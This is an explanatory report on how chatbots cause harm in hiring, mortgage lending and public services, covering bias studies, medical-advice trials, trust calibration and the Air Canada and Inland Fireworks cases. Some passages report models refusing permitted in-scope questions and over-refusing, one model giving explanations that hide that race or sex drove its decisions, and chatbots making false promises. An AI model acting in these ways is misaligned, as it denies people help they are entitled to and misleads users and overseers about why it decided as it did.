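Employers who use the same chatbot will not get identical judgements, because their instructions and job descriptions differ. But even employers who use different chatbots may not get independent judgements. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that models from different companies can reject the same people, especially if the models share training data or other components.

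### Experiments on mortgages

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, made six versions of each of 1,000 real American mortgage applications, listing the applicant as Black or white and giving them one of three credit scores. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. It recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. On average, a white applicant's credit score would have to fall by about 120 points to reduce approvals by the same amount.

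The recommended interest rates were also 0.35 percentage points higher for Black applicants, and the gap was wider for people with weaker credit. For a Black borrower with a credit score of 654 and an average-sized loan of $334,000, the higher rate would add about $35,700 in interest over 30 years. All eight models in the study recommended higher rates for Black applicants.

Lenders may not use race in these decisions, so the researchers also tested weaker clues to race. When only the name suggested race, the approval gap fell to 1.3 points and the interest gap to 0.10 points. When the clue was the city, the interest gap was 0.06 points and the approval gap could have been due to chance. Even when race was stated, telling GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias" removed the approval gap and cut the interest gap from 0.35 to 0.14 points.

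Later studies differ on how much of this bias remains. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) found no bias in open models' mortgage recommendations when only the applicant's name changed, although the models still represented race internally.

Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, changed the applicant's neighbourhood instead of the name. They took 8,373 real applications from areas with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations and made a copy of each, changing the location to a mostly white area of similar relative income in the same metropolitan region. The applicant's finances stayed the same, but the model's input included the area's percentage of minority residents. Three of the four small open models denied the minority-area version significantly more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic areas in New York, where Llama 3.1 denied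 54.7% of applications, compared with 34.0% of the same applications when they were moved to white areas. The approval rates were therefore 45.3% and 66.0%, which gives an adverse impact ratio of 0.69.

The fourth model, Mistral, denied both versions at nearly the same rate but gave different reasons, a difference that an audit counting only approvals would have missed. Among applications from Hispanic areas in New York where it denied both versions, it cited "Other" for 51.3% of the minority-area versions and 7.7% of the white-area ones. Applicants given "Other" as the reason have nothing specific to fix, as they would if the reason were too much debt.

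The models' reasons matched the real lenders' reasons poorly, so the models were not simply copying lenders. A finance-trained version of Llama cited bad credit history more often for minority areas, even though the applications contained no credit history. That lack of information may have exaggerated the gaps, because the models had little else to base their decisions on. Real lenders had turned down every one of these applications, so the results may not hold for stronger ones.

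### Experiments on hiring

In hiring, newer models often favour Black-named candidates over white-named ones. Gao and colleagues gave 14 models pairs of invented candidates, differing only in their names, for about 6,000 real job advertisements. The model had to answer yes or no to a phone interview. GPT-3.5, from 2023, chose white-named candidates 2.12 percentage points more often than Black-named ones. The 13 newer models either showed no significant gap or favoured Black-named candidates, by up to 3 points. Most of the newer models also favoured women, though GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

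*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) shows that how much models discriminate in hiring depends heavily on the prompt. Karvonen and Marks told every model not to discriminate. Given a simple prompt and a résumé, the models hardly discriminated. But when the prompt included details that a real employer might add, such as a description of the company's culture from its careers page or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps in interview rates of up to 12% appeared, always in favour of Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

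Karvonen and Marks suspected that phrases about diversity in the company description caused the bias, but removing them made little difference. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the racial gap in one set-up, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

The models' explanations would not have helped a recruiter find the bias. In 63 cases where Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or sex, its reasoning never mentioned either and instead made ordinary remarks about skills and experience.

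Changing the models from the inside did work. Karvonen and Marks found the patterns in the models' internal numbers that distinguished Black from white candidates and men from women, and moved them to the midpoint between the groups while the models were running. This brought the gaps below 2.5% in every test, usually with little loss of general ability, although one model lost 3.7 points on a knowledge test. An employer that uses a commercial chatbot doesn't have access to the model's internals, so the developer would have to make this change.

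### Why the direction changes

The small Llama 3.1 model showed opposite biases in two of these studies. It favoured Black job candidates the most of the 14 models that Gao and colleagues tested, but it was the most biased against minority neighbourhoods of the four that Agarwal and colleagues tested. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether Llama 3.1 is biased for or against Black people without specifying the task.

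Gao and colleagues think that training after 2023 moved models away from favouring white candidates, and at first overcorrected. Developers have had good reason to work on résumé screening, since swapping names on résumés is the best-known test of discrimination. The same training may not carry over to a mortgage form that lists a "minority population percentage", which looks quite different from a résumé. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it.

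The wording of a task also affects a chatbot's judgements. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that most recent studies find that models favour women. But it also describes a study in which advertisements for jobs in male-dominated fields stressed leadership and technical skill, and ChatGPT's judgements of candidates showed the same slant.

Instructions to be fair also have unpredictable effects. "Use no bias" worked well for GPT-4 Turbo. In the neighbourhood study, telling Llama 3.1 to ignore the area's population cut its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 percentage points, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. An employer or lender has to test the exact model and prompt it uses, and retest them whenever either changes.

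### Whether a human reviewer corrects the model

Companies often answer these findings by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. Wilson and colleagues tested how much protection this gives by asking 528 people in the United States to choose three of five candidates for a job. Two candidates were white and two belonged to one other racial group, and these four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuitable. In some rounds, participants saw recommendations that they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had set how biased the recommendations were.

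People choosing candidates for well-paid jobs without AI recommendations picked mostly white candidates 49% of the time. This share rose to 75% when the AI favoured white candidates in about 74% of cases, which was close to the bias of real models. It was 90% when the AI recommended only white candidates and 9% when the AI recommended only candidates of other races. In some conditions, people who called the recommendations poor still shifted towards them.

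The experiment may overstate the problem. Because the candidates were equally good, following the recommendation was a reasonable way to break a tie, and a real recruiter might overrule a model that preferred someone clearly worse. The participants were also recruited online and had only four minutes per round. But real recruiters are often rushed too, and each participant saw only a few decisions, which can be too few to reveal a bias that is obvious across 500.

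A reviewer also cannot correct rejections she never checks. Take the model that recommends 500 of 1,000 applicants from one group and 300 of 1,000 from another. If a reviewer checks one in ten of its rejections and reverses half of those, she adds 25 people from the first group and 35 from the second. The totals become 525 and 335, and the adverse impact ratio rises only from 0.60 to 0.64.

Reviewers might do better if they recorded their own choice before seeing the model's, though this would take up much of the time the model was meant to save. Wilson and colleagues had people take a test of unconscious bias first. Choices that went against racial stereotypes rose by about 13%, but the individual comparisons were not statistically significant. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* concludes that rules requiring a human in the loop are not enough, because people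 cannot adequately spot and correct the model's bias.

### Whether human decisions are worse

The other common reply is that people discriminate too, which is a strong point in hiring. In the experiment with 108 large companies, applicants with white-sounding names got callbacks 1.6 percentage points more often than applicants with Black-sounding names at the same employers. A model such as GPT-5.4-mini, which showed no significant gap in a similar test, could be an improvement, but a model that favours Black candidates by 3 points would replace one kind of unfairness with another.

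The reply is weaker for mortgages. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, finds that differences in applicants' financial risk explain most of the racial gap in real denials. Risks that the researchers could not observe directly explain at least part of the remaining 1 to 2 percentage points. GPT-4 Turbo's gap was far larger than that remainder when it was given the applicant's race (8.5 points), but about the same size when it was given only a name (1.3 points).

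*Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* finds that automated underwriting is associated with smaller racial gaps in who gets a loan, but slightly larger gaps in what borrowers pay. Automated underwriting uses specialised tools for assessing mortgages, so these results are weak evidence about a chatbot that a loan officer consults informally.

One clear advantage of models is that they are easier to test than recruiters. Nobody could ask 495 recruiters to judge the same 939 people again under controlled conditions, as pymetrics did with its models. But this helps applicants only if someone runs the test and acts on the result.

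### From simulated decisions to real ones

No applicant lost a job or a loan in the experiments with language models. Bowen and colleagues chose underwriting because it makes a good test, and do not expect lenders to use an off-the-shelf model directly for it. Karvonen and Marks left out detailed job descriptions, which a real recruiter would normally provide. None of the experiments covers tenant screening, so their evidence on housing is mainly about who can buy a home.

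The pymetrics records are the best field evidence because the applicants were real and the recommendations went to real employers. If the models for positions with low ratios had recommended every group at the rate of the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have been recommended. These figures don't count lost jobs, because a recommendation only got an applicant considered and the researchers do not know whom the employers finally hired. The models were also older than those behind today's chatbots and of a different kind. More records may come out through lawsuits such as the one against Workday, a maker of hiring software.

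Employers could produce better evidence by keeping each model's recommendations and the final decisions, and working out the ratio for every job. A small employer would often learn little from this. If 20 people from each of two groups apply and the model recommends 10 from one and 6 from the other, the ratio is 0.6, but the difference could easily be luck. At the same rates, it would take nearly 50 applicants from each group to rule out luck by the usual statistical standard. The company that supplies the software may have enough data, provided it analyses jobs separately, since an average across all its customers could hide low ratios in some jobs.

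## How these harms damage communication between people and chatbots

Participants in the hiring experiment had to decide how far to rely on recommendations they could not easily check. Anyone who asks a chatbot a question has to make the same decision, and people tend to make it using habits learned from talking to one another, which assume that a speaker follows certain norms. When a chatbot breaks those norms, people may trust it too much, and they may trust it too little once they discover the problem.

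### What listeners expect of a speaker

The philosopher Paul Grice described conversation as a joint activity with a purpose. His cooperative principle holds that each contribution should be what that purpose requires at that point. He divided the principle into four maxims. Quantity means giving as much information as the purpose requires and not much more. Quality means saying nothing that one believes is false or has too little evidence for. Relation means being relevant. Manner means being clear and avoiding ambiguity and needless length.

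Listeners use these maxims to work out things the speaker has not said. *Conversational Alignment With Artificial Intelligence in Context* (Sterken and Kirkpatrick, 2025) gives the example of a parent who asks whether a child has finished dinner. The child replies, "I have eaten my carrots." The parent infers that other food is left on the plate, because a child who had eaten everything would have said so.

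The same reasoning can mislead somebody talking to a chatbot. Suppose a claimant is two days late with her appeal, and the benefits office's chatbot tells her only that the limit was 30 days. She will probably conclude that she can no longer appeal, because an official who knew that the office accepts some late appeals would surely have mentioned it. But the chatbot may have left this out because its search did not retrieve the right page.

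*In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2022) argues that a successful chatbot has to learn Grice's maxims, but that the maxims alone don't determine what it should say, because what satisfies them depends on the setting. A scientific paper needs precise language and support for most of its claims, a school textbook can simplify, and statements in fiction need not be true.

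They also distinguish five kinds of utterance, using a standard classification in philosophy and linguistics. Each kind succeeds or fails in its own way. The examples here are invented.

| Kind | What it does | How to judge it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive | Describes the world | Is it true? | "The deadline is 2 April." |
| Directive | Tries to get the listener to act | Does it serve an end the listener has reason to pursue? | "Post the form today." |
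| Expressive | Expresses a state of mind | Does the speaker have that state of mind? | "I'm sorry your payments stopped." |
| Performative | Changes something by declaring it | Does the speaker have the authority to change it? | "Your appeal is now registered." |
| Commissive | Commits the speaker to a future act | Does the speaker do it? | "Someone will ring you tomorrow." |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel conclude that there is unlikely to be "a single evaluative yardstick" for everything a chatbot produces. This is a problem for the accuracy tests described earlier, which deal almost entirely with factual claims. A tester who checks a conversation for false statements would find nothing wrong with the promise "Someone will ring you tomorrow", even if the office has no staff to make the call.

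They advise that chatbots should avoid performatives in most contexts, and should probably avoid promises if they lack lasting memory or the means to keep them. They are also wary of expressives, but think a therapy chatbot's "I'm sorry to hear that" may be justified if it helps the patient and the patient understands what the chatbot is. Some of this depends on which systems the deployer has connected to the chatbot. For example, a chatbot with access to the office's appeals system could truthfully announce that it has registered an appeal.

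### Which norm each harm breaks

A chatbot that gives a wrong deadline breaks the maxim of quality. A lucky guess breaks it too, because the maxim also forbids statements made without enough evidence. An answer that leaves out an exception breaks the maxim of quantity, and a warning at the bottom of a very long reply breaks the maxim of manner. A correct rule for the wrong state breaks the maxim of relation, and if the chatbot presents that rule as the one that applies to the user, it also breaks the maxim of quality.

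Air Canada's chatbot in effect made a promise it could not keep, known as a failed commissive, when it told a passenger that he could claim a discount retroactively. The airline then refused the discount. The passenger could not tell from the wording that the chatbot lacked the authority to offer it.

An unexplained refusal gives users too little information, even though it contains no false statement. They have to guess the reason and may guess wrongly, as America.gov's users could have done. Grice allowed speakers to opt out of a conversation openly, for example by saying that their lips are sealed. A chatbot also opts out openly when it explains its refusal and points to another source.

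The maxims are less helpful when a chatbot judges people by their dialect. If it gives a vague answer to someone who writes in African American English, an inspector could fault the answer for saying too little. But the answer is unfair because other people get better ones, and the maxims apply to one conversation at a time. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cover this with a separate ideal for public and political settings, where people have equal standing and a chatbot should therefore treat every user as worthy of respect and consideration. A public office's chatbot can therefore fail a user even if its answer would have been good enough for someone who knew more.

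### Keeping track of what both sides take for granted

How much a speaker needs to say depends on what the listener already knows. Philosophers call the information that people in a conversation take for granted as shared their "common ground". In Robert Stalnaker's influential account, each statement is a proposal to add something to the common ground. If the listener accepts it, both can build on it without repeating it.

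Conversations go wrong when the two sides have different ideas of what they have both understood. Suppose a claimant has had two letters, one stopping her benefit and one asking her to repay some money, and she asks a chatbot about "the letter". If she means the first and the chatbot answers about the second, they could exchange several messages that seem sensible before she notices. Two people usually clear up this kind of mix-up quickly, because one of them looks puzzled or asks which letter the other means.

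Sterken and Kirkpatrick list 11 things a chatbot should do to handle context as people do, such as keeping track of the common ground, pointing out misunderstandings, and letting users ask what it has assumed about them. They argue that the design of current language models may fundamentally limit how well chatbots can do these things. A model can process only a certain amount of text at once, known as its context window. In a long conversation, the earliest messages may drop out of it, and the model can then contradict its own advice.

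To keep a chatbot from losing track of a long conversation, developers can have the model summarise earlier messages, but a summary may lose important details. They can enlarge the context window, which costs more. They can also store facts outside the conversation and look them up when needed, which works only if the lookup finds the right ones. Keeping more text may lead the model to mix up separate topics, because it handles the whole conversation as one long string. In Sterken and Kirkpatrick's example, a customer asks about a software bug and later about a bill, and gets troubleshooting steps in reply to the question about the bill.

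They also point out that users have to supply much of the context. Two colleagues discussing a conflict at work both know what kind of workplace it is, but a chatbot has to be told. If the user leaves this out, the advice may mix the customs of companies, universities and gig work. This is hardest on people who don't know which details matter, and they are often the ones who most need advice.

Sterken and Kirkpatrick support their case with argument and invented examples instead of experiments, and parts of it are out of date. Context windows have grown, and a question about a deadline would not fill one anyway. They also write that nobody can persuade a chatbot to be sarcastic without breaking its safeguards, but many current chatbots will be sarcastic on request. Their point about the risk of mixing up topics is less dated, since larger windows and stored memories give a model more material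 to mix up.

Records from a real service show that chatbots do lose track of conversations. Motnikar, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations*, studied a careers chatbot, built on ChatGPT, that a large European public employment service launched in early 2024. From 16,908 sessions, they selected 187 in which people mentioned sensitive matters such as illness, disability or money trouble, and examined all 593 replies. The most common problem, in 25.8% of cases, was losing track of the conversation. The chatbot suggested teaching to someone who had said they no longer wanted to teach, and it treated one user's answer as a new question.

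Unclear language was the rarest problem, at about 6%, so most replies read well even when the chatbot had failed to follow the conversation. The chatbot also refused to answer some questions within its field, such as one about basic computer training, and gave a wrong address and phone number. These figures depend on the coders' judgement and come from sensitive conversations with an early system, so they are not an error rate for chatbots in general.

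To maintain common ground, a chatbot also has to separate what is true from what the user believes. Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify...* describes a study that put 13,000 questions to 24 models, including GPT-4o. The newest were more than 90% reliable at telling true statements from false ones, but they had difficulty when a sentence began "I believe that". If a claimant wrongly writes that she believes she has 60 days, a useful reply has to give the right limit and also recognise that she has been planning around the wrong one.

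Sterken and Kirkpatrick suggest that chatbots should check their assumptions ("Just to confirm, you want examples relevant to Southeast Asia?") and point out conflicting instructions. At the benefits office, the chatbot could begin by asking for the date and title of the letter. Such checks would make every conversation a little longer, even when the chatbot had understood, so they make most sense for questions where a misunderstanding would be harmful.

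### Too little support and too much

*LCAM* (Reani and Tian, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of failure. In "underfit", a chatbot gives too little support, for example by burying a warning or leaving a term undefined. In "overreach", it does too much, for example by assuming it knows what the user wants or making her decision for her.

They look for both kinds of failure at five levels: whether the user notices what matters, whether she and the chatbot mean the same thing, whether its tone is suitable, whether she can reason with the answer, and whether she understands its authority and limits. Failures at different levels can need different repairs. For example, the office should move a warning that is in the last line of a long reply, but rewrite one that is prominent and only says "time limits may apply".

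Refusals can fail by giving too little support or by overreaching. Reani and Tian put hidden limits in the first category and over-refusal in the second, because an over-cautious chatbot restricts the user more than the risk justifies.

Reani and Tian acknowledge that their scheme is conceptual. They demonstrate it on one published counselling conversation and have not tested whether different people would classify the same conversation the same way. The scheme can help a deployer decide what to look for, but it provides no evidence of how common each failure is.

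### Where medical conversations failed

Medicine provides the best evidence that good answers can fail to reach people in conversations with chatbots. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in Britain and gave them written scenarios from a set of ten. Each participant imagined being the patient and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They also named the medical conditions that informed their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

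The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high as the chatbot users', so if a third of the users succeeded, a little under half of the control group did. The models alone chose the right action 56.3% of the time. Their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from the control group.

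The transcripts show where the right answers went missing.

| Stage | Relevant condition named |
|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model, at some point in its conversation with a user | About 69% |
| User's final answer | Under 34.5% |

About 26 percentage points of the loss came before the model made a useful suggestion, often because the model didn't have the facts. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The maxim of quantity was hard for these users to follow because patients may not know which symptoms matter.

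Doctors deal with this by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and interviewing the patient matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients. Models seem weaker at interviewing than at reasoning about the results. *MentalHospital* (2026) compared 12 models with eight human experts in simulated psychiatric consultations. The best models scored higher than the experts on diagnostic rigour (3.14 against 2.54) but lower on the professionalism of their interviewing (3.72 against 4.25).

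At least another 34 points were lost between the model's suggestion and the user's final answer. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so users could barely tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

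The models also made mistakes of their own. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Common chatbot tests would have missed most of these problems. When the researchers replaced the human participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patient named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and its scores on each scenario did not predict how well people did. The chatbots also did well on exam questions about the same conditions, but in several cases they scored above 80% while users succeeded less than 20% of the time.

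The participants were not ill. People with real symptoms might describe them more fully, or might panic and describe them worse. The models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical tests but think it is unclear whether real users would benefit.

Evidence on a newer product, OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, is mixed. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites an evaluation in which the chatbot advised waiting 24 to 48 hours in more than half of the emergencies. In borderline cases, its advice also shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when the message said that family or friends had played down the symptoms. But *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), a partial replication with six other recent models, attributes some of the measured failure to how the test presented its cases.

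### How well people judge a chatbot's answers

Users in the medical trial had trouble choosing among suggestions. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues studied this difficulty directly in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). They showed 301 people questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now old. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal probabilities, which users normally don't see.

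On the multiple-choice questions, people generally thought the models were more accurate than they were. People were also poor at telling the models' right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the models' internal probabilities ranked the right one higher about 75% to 78% of the time. People's estimates did so only about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that their explanations did not convey.

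Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. This gives developers an incentive to make chatbots write more, because longer explanations can make them seem more trustworthy. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) found that ten laypeople rated several models' medical answers about equally favourably. That sample is tiny, but the result fits the larger study.

Steyvers and colleagues found that people had less confidence in answers that began "I am not sure" than in those that began "I am sure". When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people judged more accurately how likely an answer was to be right, and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

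But this did not help them answer the questions. Most participants knew little about the subjects. When they replaced the model's answer with their own, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. A warning that an answer is doubtful is much more useful to people who can check a reliable page or ask staff.

The chatbot also needs an accurate measure of its own confidence. Steyvers and colleagues took this measure from the model's internal probabilities. Asking a model how sure it is may not work as well. In *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions*, ChatGPT-5 had the highest accuracy of the eight models, but its confidence was not significantly correlated with whether it was right (−0.09).

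### What good judgement is worth

Calibrated reliance means accepting a system's answers when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. Nobody does this perfectly, but partial success still reduces errors. Suppose a chatbot gives someone 100 answers, of which 80 are right. If she accepts them all, she acts on 20 errors. If she accepts 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, she acts on 8 errors but also rejects 8 right answers.

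| What she accepts | Errors accepted | Good answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 20 | 0 |
| 90% of right answers, 40% of wrong ones | 8 | 8 |
| 90% of right answers, 72% of wrong ones | About 14 | 8 |
| Nothing | 0 | 80 |

The user in the second row is unusually perceptive. She tells right answers from wrong ones about as well as the models' internal probabilities did in the study by Steyvers and colleagues. The user in the third row performs closer to the level of the study's participants.

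Whether she should use the chatbot at all depends on how much harm an error does. Let h be the harm from accepting a wrong answer, measured against the benefit of accepting a right one. Her total benefit is then

good answers accepted − h × errors accepted

If she accepts everything, this is 80 − 20h, which is positive only when h is below 4. For the perceptive user it is 72 − 8h, which is positive only when h is below 9. When a wrong answer does six times as much harm as a right one does good, the perceptive user gains from the chatbot, but the user who accepts everything would be better off without it. So would the user in the third row, whose limit is 5.

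People can do even worse than this. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when a model gave neither sources nor explanations, participants agreed with 78.2% of its wrong answers and 67.2% of its right ones. The researchers picked questions that most people get wrong, and they warn that the result may not apply more widely, but it may well apply to other questions with a popular wrong answer, such as one about a deadline that changed last year.

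The right amount of doubt also falls as a chatbot improves. Suppose 95 of the 100 answers are right and the perceptive user judges them as before. She now rejects 3 errors, but also between 9 and 10 good answers. Her doubt is worthwhile only if an error does more than three times as much harm as a good answer does good. With the weaker chatbot, the threshold was about two-thirds as much. Somebody who formed their opinion of chatbots a few years ago may therefore reject too much today.

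### From too much trust to too little

People can trust a chatbot too much at first because they are slow to notice its mistakes. The claimant who trusted the 60-day limit had no sign of trouble until after she posted her appeal on 20 April. Before then, the chatbot may have answered several easier questions correctly for her, and each correct answer would have made it seem more reliable.

People also judge what a chatbot can do from a few of its answers. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* describes research on how people form these judgements. Someone whose friend is fussy about grammar will expect that friend to be good at constructing sentences too, and people generalise about language models in a similar way. These generalisations often mislead them, because models can do well on a hard question and then fail an easier one.

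The same habit can lead people to distrust a chatbot in general after finding one mistake. If an official gives a claimant the wrong deadline, she can reasonably wonder what else he has got wrong. But if a chatbot's error came from a single outdated page, it is little evidence about the chatbot's other answers. The claimant can't see where the error came from, so she may distrust all of the chatbot's answers, even after the office has removed the page.

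Refusals can have a similar effect. *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (2026) cites research suggesting that failing to explain an error can damage trust, and that users may see a chatbot's silence afterwards as abandonment. It also notes that models often refuse when something goes wrong, so a user may get a refusal when she needs an explanation.

Admitting the mistake seems to help. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) reports an experiment with social chatbots in which people corrected their false belief equally well whether the correction came from the chatbot itself or from elsewhere, but only self-correction avoided making the chatbot seem less credible. Even then, some participants' trust did not fully recover. People may be less forgiving of a benefits office than of a social chatbot when money is at stake. The office would also need a way to reach people who had already left with the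 wrong date.

Some loss of trust after an error is reasonable, and a deployer should not try to restore all of it. Reani and Tian argue that trust is desirable only when it matches what a system can do. An apology that makes people trust an unreliable chatbot as much as before would leave them vulnerable to its next mistake.

Distrust can also make a chatbot's answers worse, because people may withhold relevant information. One participant in the medical trial seems to have held back some facts to test the model's suggestions against them later. Someone whose harmless question was refused might leave out the detail she thinks caused the refusal, even if it affects the answer.

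People who get poorer answers because of how they write have good reason to be wary of chatbots, but they seldom know that their answers are poorer. Some will trust those answers. Others will stop using the chatbot, and if the deployer then improves it using the conversations of those who stay, it may serve the people who left even less well. This sequence is plausible, but the evidence for its steps comes from separate experiments, none of which followed the same people from their first answer until they stopped using the chatbot.

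### Whether conversational norms apply to a tool

One objection to this approach is that a chatbot is a tool, like a calculator or a search box, so it has no purposes to share with anyone and cannot make a promise. On this view, people who read meaning into what a chatbot leaves out have misunderstood the machine, and the remedy is to teach them how it works and to reduce its error rate.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel partly agree. They take no position on whether such systems could have minds, but they hold that existing chatbots are not moral agents and bear no moral responsibility for what they produce. Blaming the benefits office's chatbot for breaking a promise would therefore make little sense.

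But the norms still describe how people interpret what they read, even when a chatbot wrote it. Motnikar and colleagues cite decades of research in which people responded socially to machines with human features. In the medical trial, two participants seemed to base their decisions on treating the chatbot as human-like, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Deployers encourage people to treat chatbots this way when they give them a friendly manner and use them where staff used to answer. Teaching people about language models might make them more careful, but they would still have to interpret ordinary sentences, which carry implications whether or not anybody intended them.

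Grice's maxims are one way to explain how these harms damage communication. Sterken and Kirkpatrick note that specialists disagree about the maxims and that some theories of communication don't use conversational norms at all. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel limit their analysis to English and leave open how far it applies to other languages. A deployer could also learn much of the same advice, such as writing clearly and explaining refusals, from ordinary usability testing. The maxims are most useful as a reminder that an answer can mislead by leaving something out.

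The objection is more convincing as advice about design. If people misjudge chatbots because chatbots resemble human speakers, a deployer can sometimes use a tool that doesn't. The benefits office could offer a form where claimants enter the date on the letter and see the last day to appeal. The medical trial gives this idea some support, since the control group, who mostly used search engines and health websites, named relevant conditions more often than the people given chatbots. But a form covers only the situations its designers thought of, and it cannot follow up on an unexpected reply. A conversation is useful when the office needs to learn something the claimant would not think to mention, but only if the chatbot asks the right questions.

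## Who is answerable when a chatbot causes harm

If a chatbot is not responsible for what it produces, a person or company must be. In a dispute over a plane fare, Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for what its chatbot said, and lost. The ruling is probably the best-known one on chatbots, though the airline had to pay only 812 Canadian dollars.

### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, and asked its chatbot about the airline's reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the date on the ticket. The reply linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out applications after travel.

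Moffatt also phoned the airline, and a representative said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. There is no evidence that the representative mentioned when to apply. Moffatt paid full price for both flights and applied for the refund on 17 November. Air Canada refused it. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out the link.

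The case went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the tribunal's written decision, treated it as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove five things:

1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care. It did, because it was selling a service to a consumer.
2. The statement was untrue or misleading. The airline's own policy page contradicted it.
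3. Air Canada had been careless. It could not explain why customers should trust the policy page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of its website against another.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement. A customer had no way of knowing which part of the website was right.
5. The reliance caused a loss. Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price.

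Air Canada argued, without saying why, that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it a remarkable argument. The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The damages should have been $20 higher, because two of the totals in the decision are wrong by $10 each and both errors reduced Moffatt's award. The fares and taxes listed in the decision give a difference of $670.88.

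The ruling has little force as precedent. Business Law Today notes that it did not come from a court, and the law professor Steve Hedley called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis (Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). Air Canada also relied on its contract terms without producing them, so Rivers never had to decide whether they protected the airline. A lawyer quoted by Daly (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, wondered whether such terms would be enforceable against a consumer.

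The airline also did not explain how its chatbot worked. Moffatt used it before ChatGPT came out, so it may well have followed a script. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the ruling as a small step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Carelessness is easy to find if somebody wrote the wrong reply into a script, but harder to find if a deployer tested a language model well and it still occasionally produces a false answer.

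The benefits claimant who posted her appeal on 20 April could not count on the same result, because she was not buying anything. American law is especially hard on people in her position. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired navy welder asked a government employee how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. The employee told him a rule that Congress had since changed, and he lost six months of payments by relying on it. The Supreme Court held that an official's wrong advice could not entitle him to money that the statute denied him. A court would have little reason to be more generous to someone who got wrong advice from a chatbot.

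### A wrong email address

The workplace safety regulator in New South Wales seized imported fireworks worth 80,000 Australian dollars from Inland Fireworks. The company wanted to challenge the seizure at the state's Industrial Relations Commission and asked ChatGPT how to apply. ChatGPT gave it an email address that did not exist. The company sent its application there a day before the deadline and got no notice that delivery had failed.

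The commission refused to accept the application or allow more time. Commissioner Julian Arndt called the case "a fairly straightforward demonstration" of the risk of relying on a chatbot without checking. The company lost the fireworks and faces a bill of more than $100,000 to destroy them. These details come from Bureau of AI's *ChatGPT gave Inland Fireworks a wrong email address* (2026), an entry in a register of AI incidents that relies on a report by the Australian broadcaster ABC.

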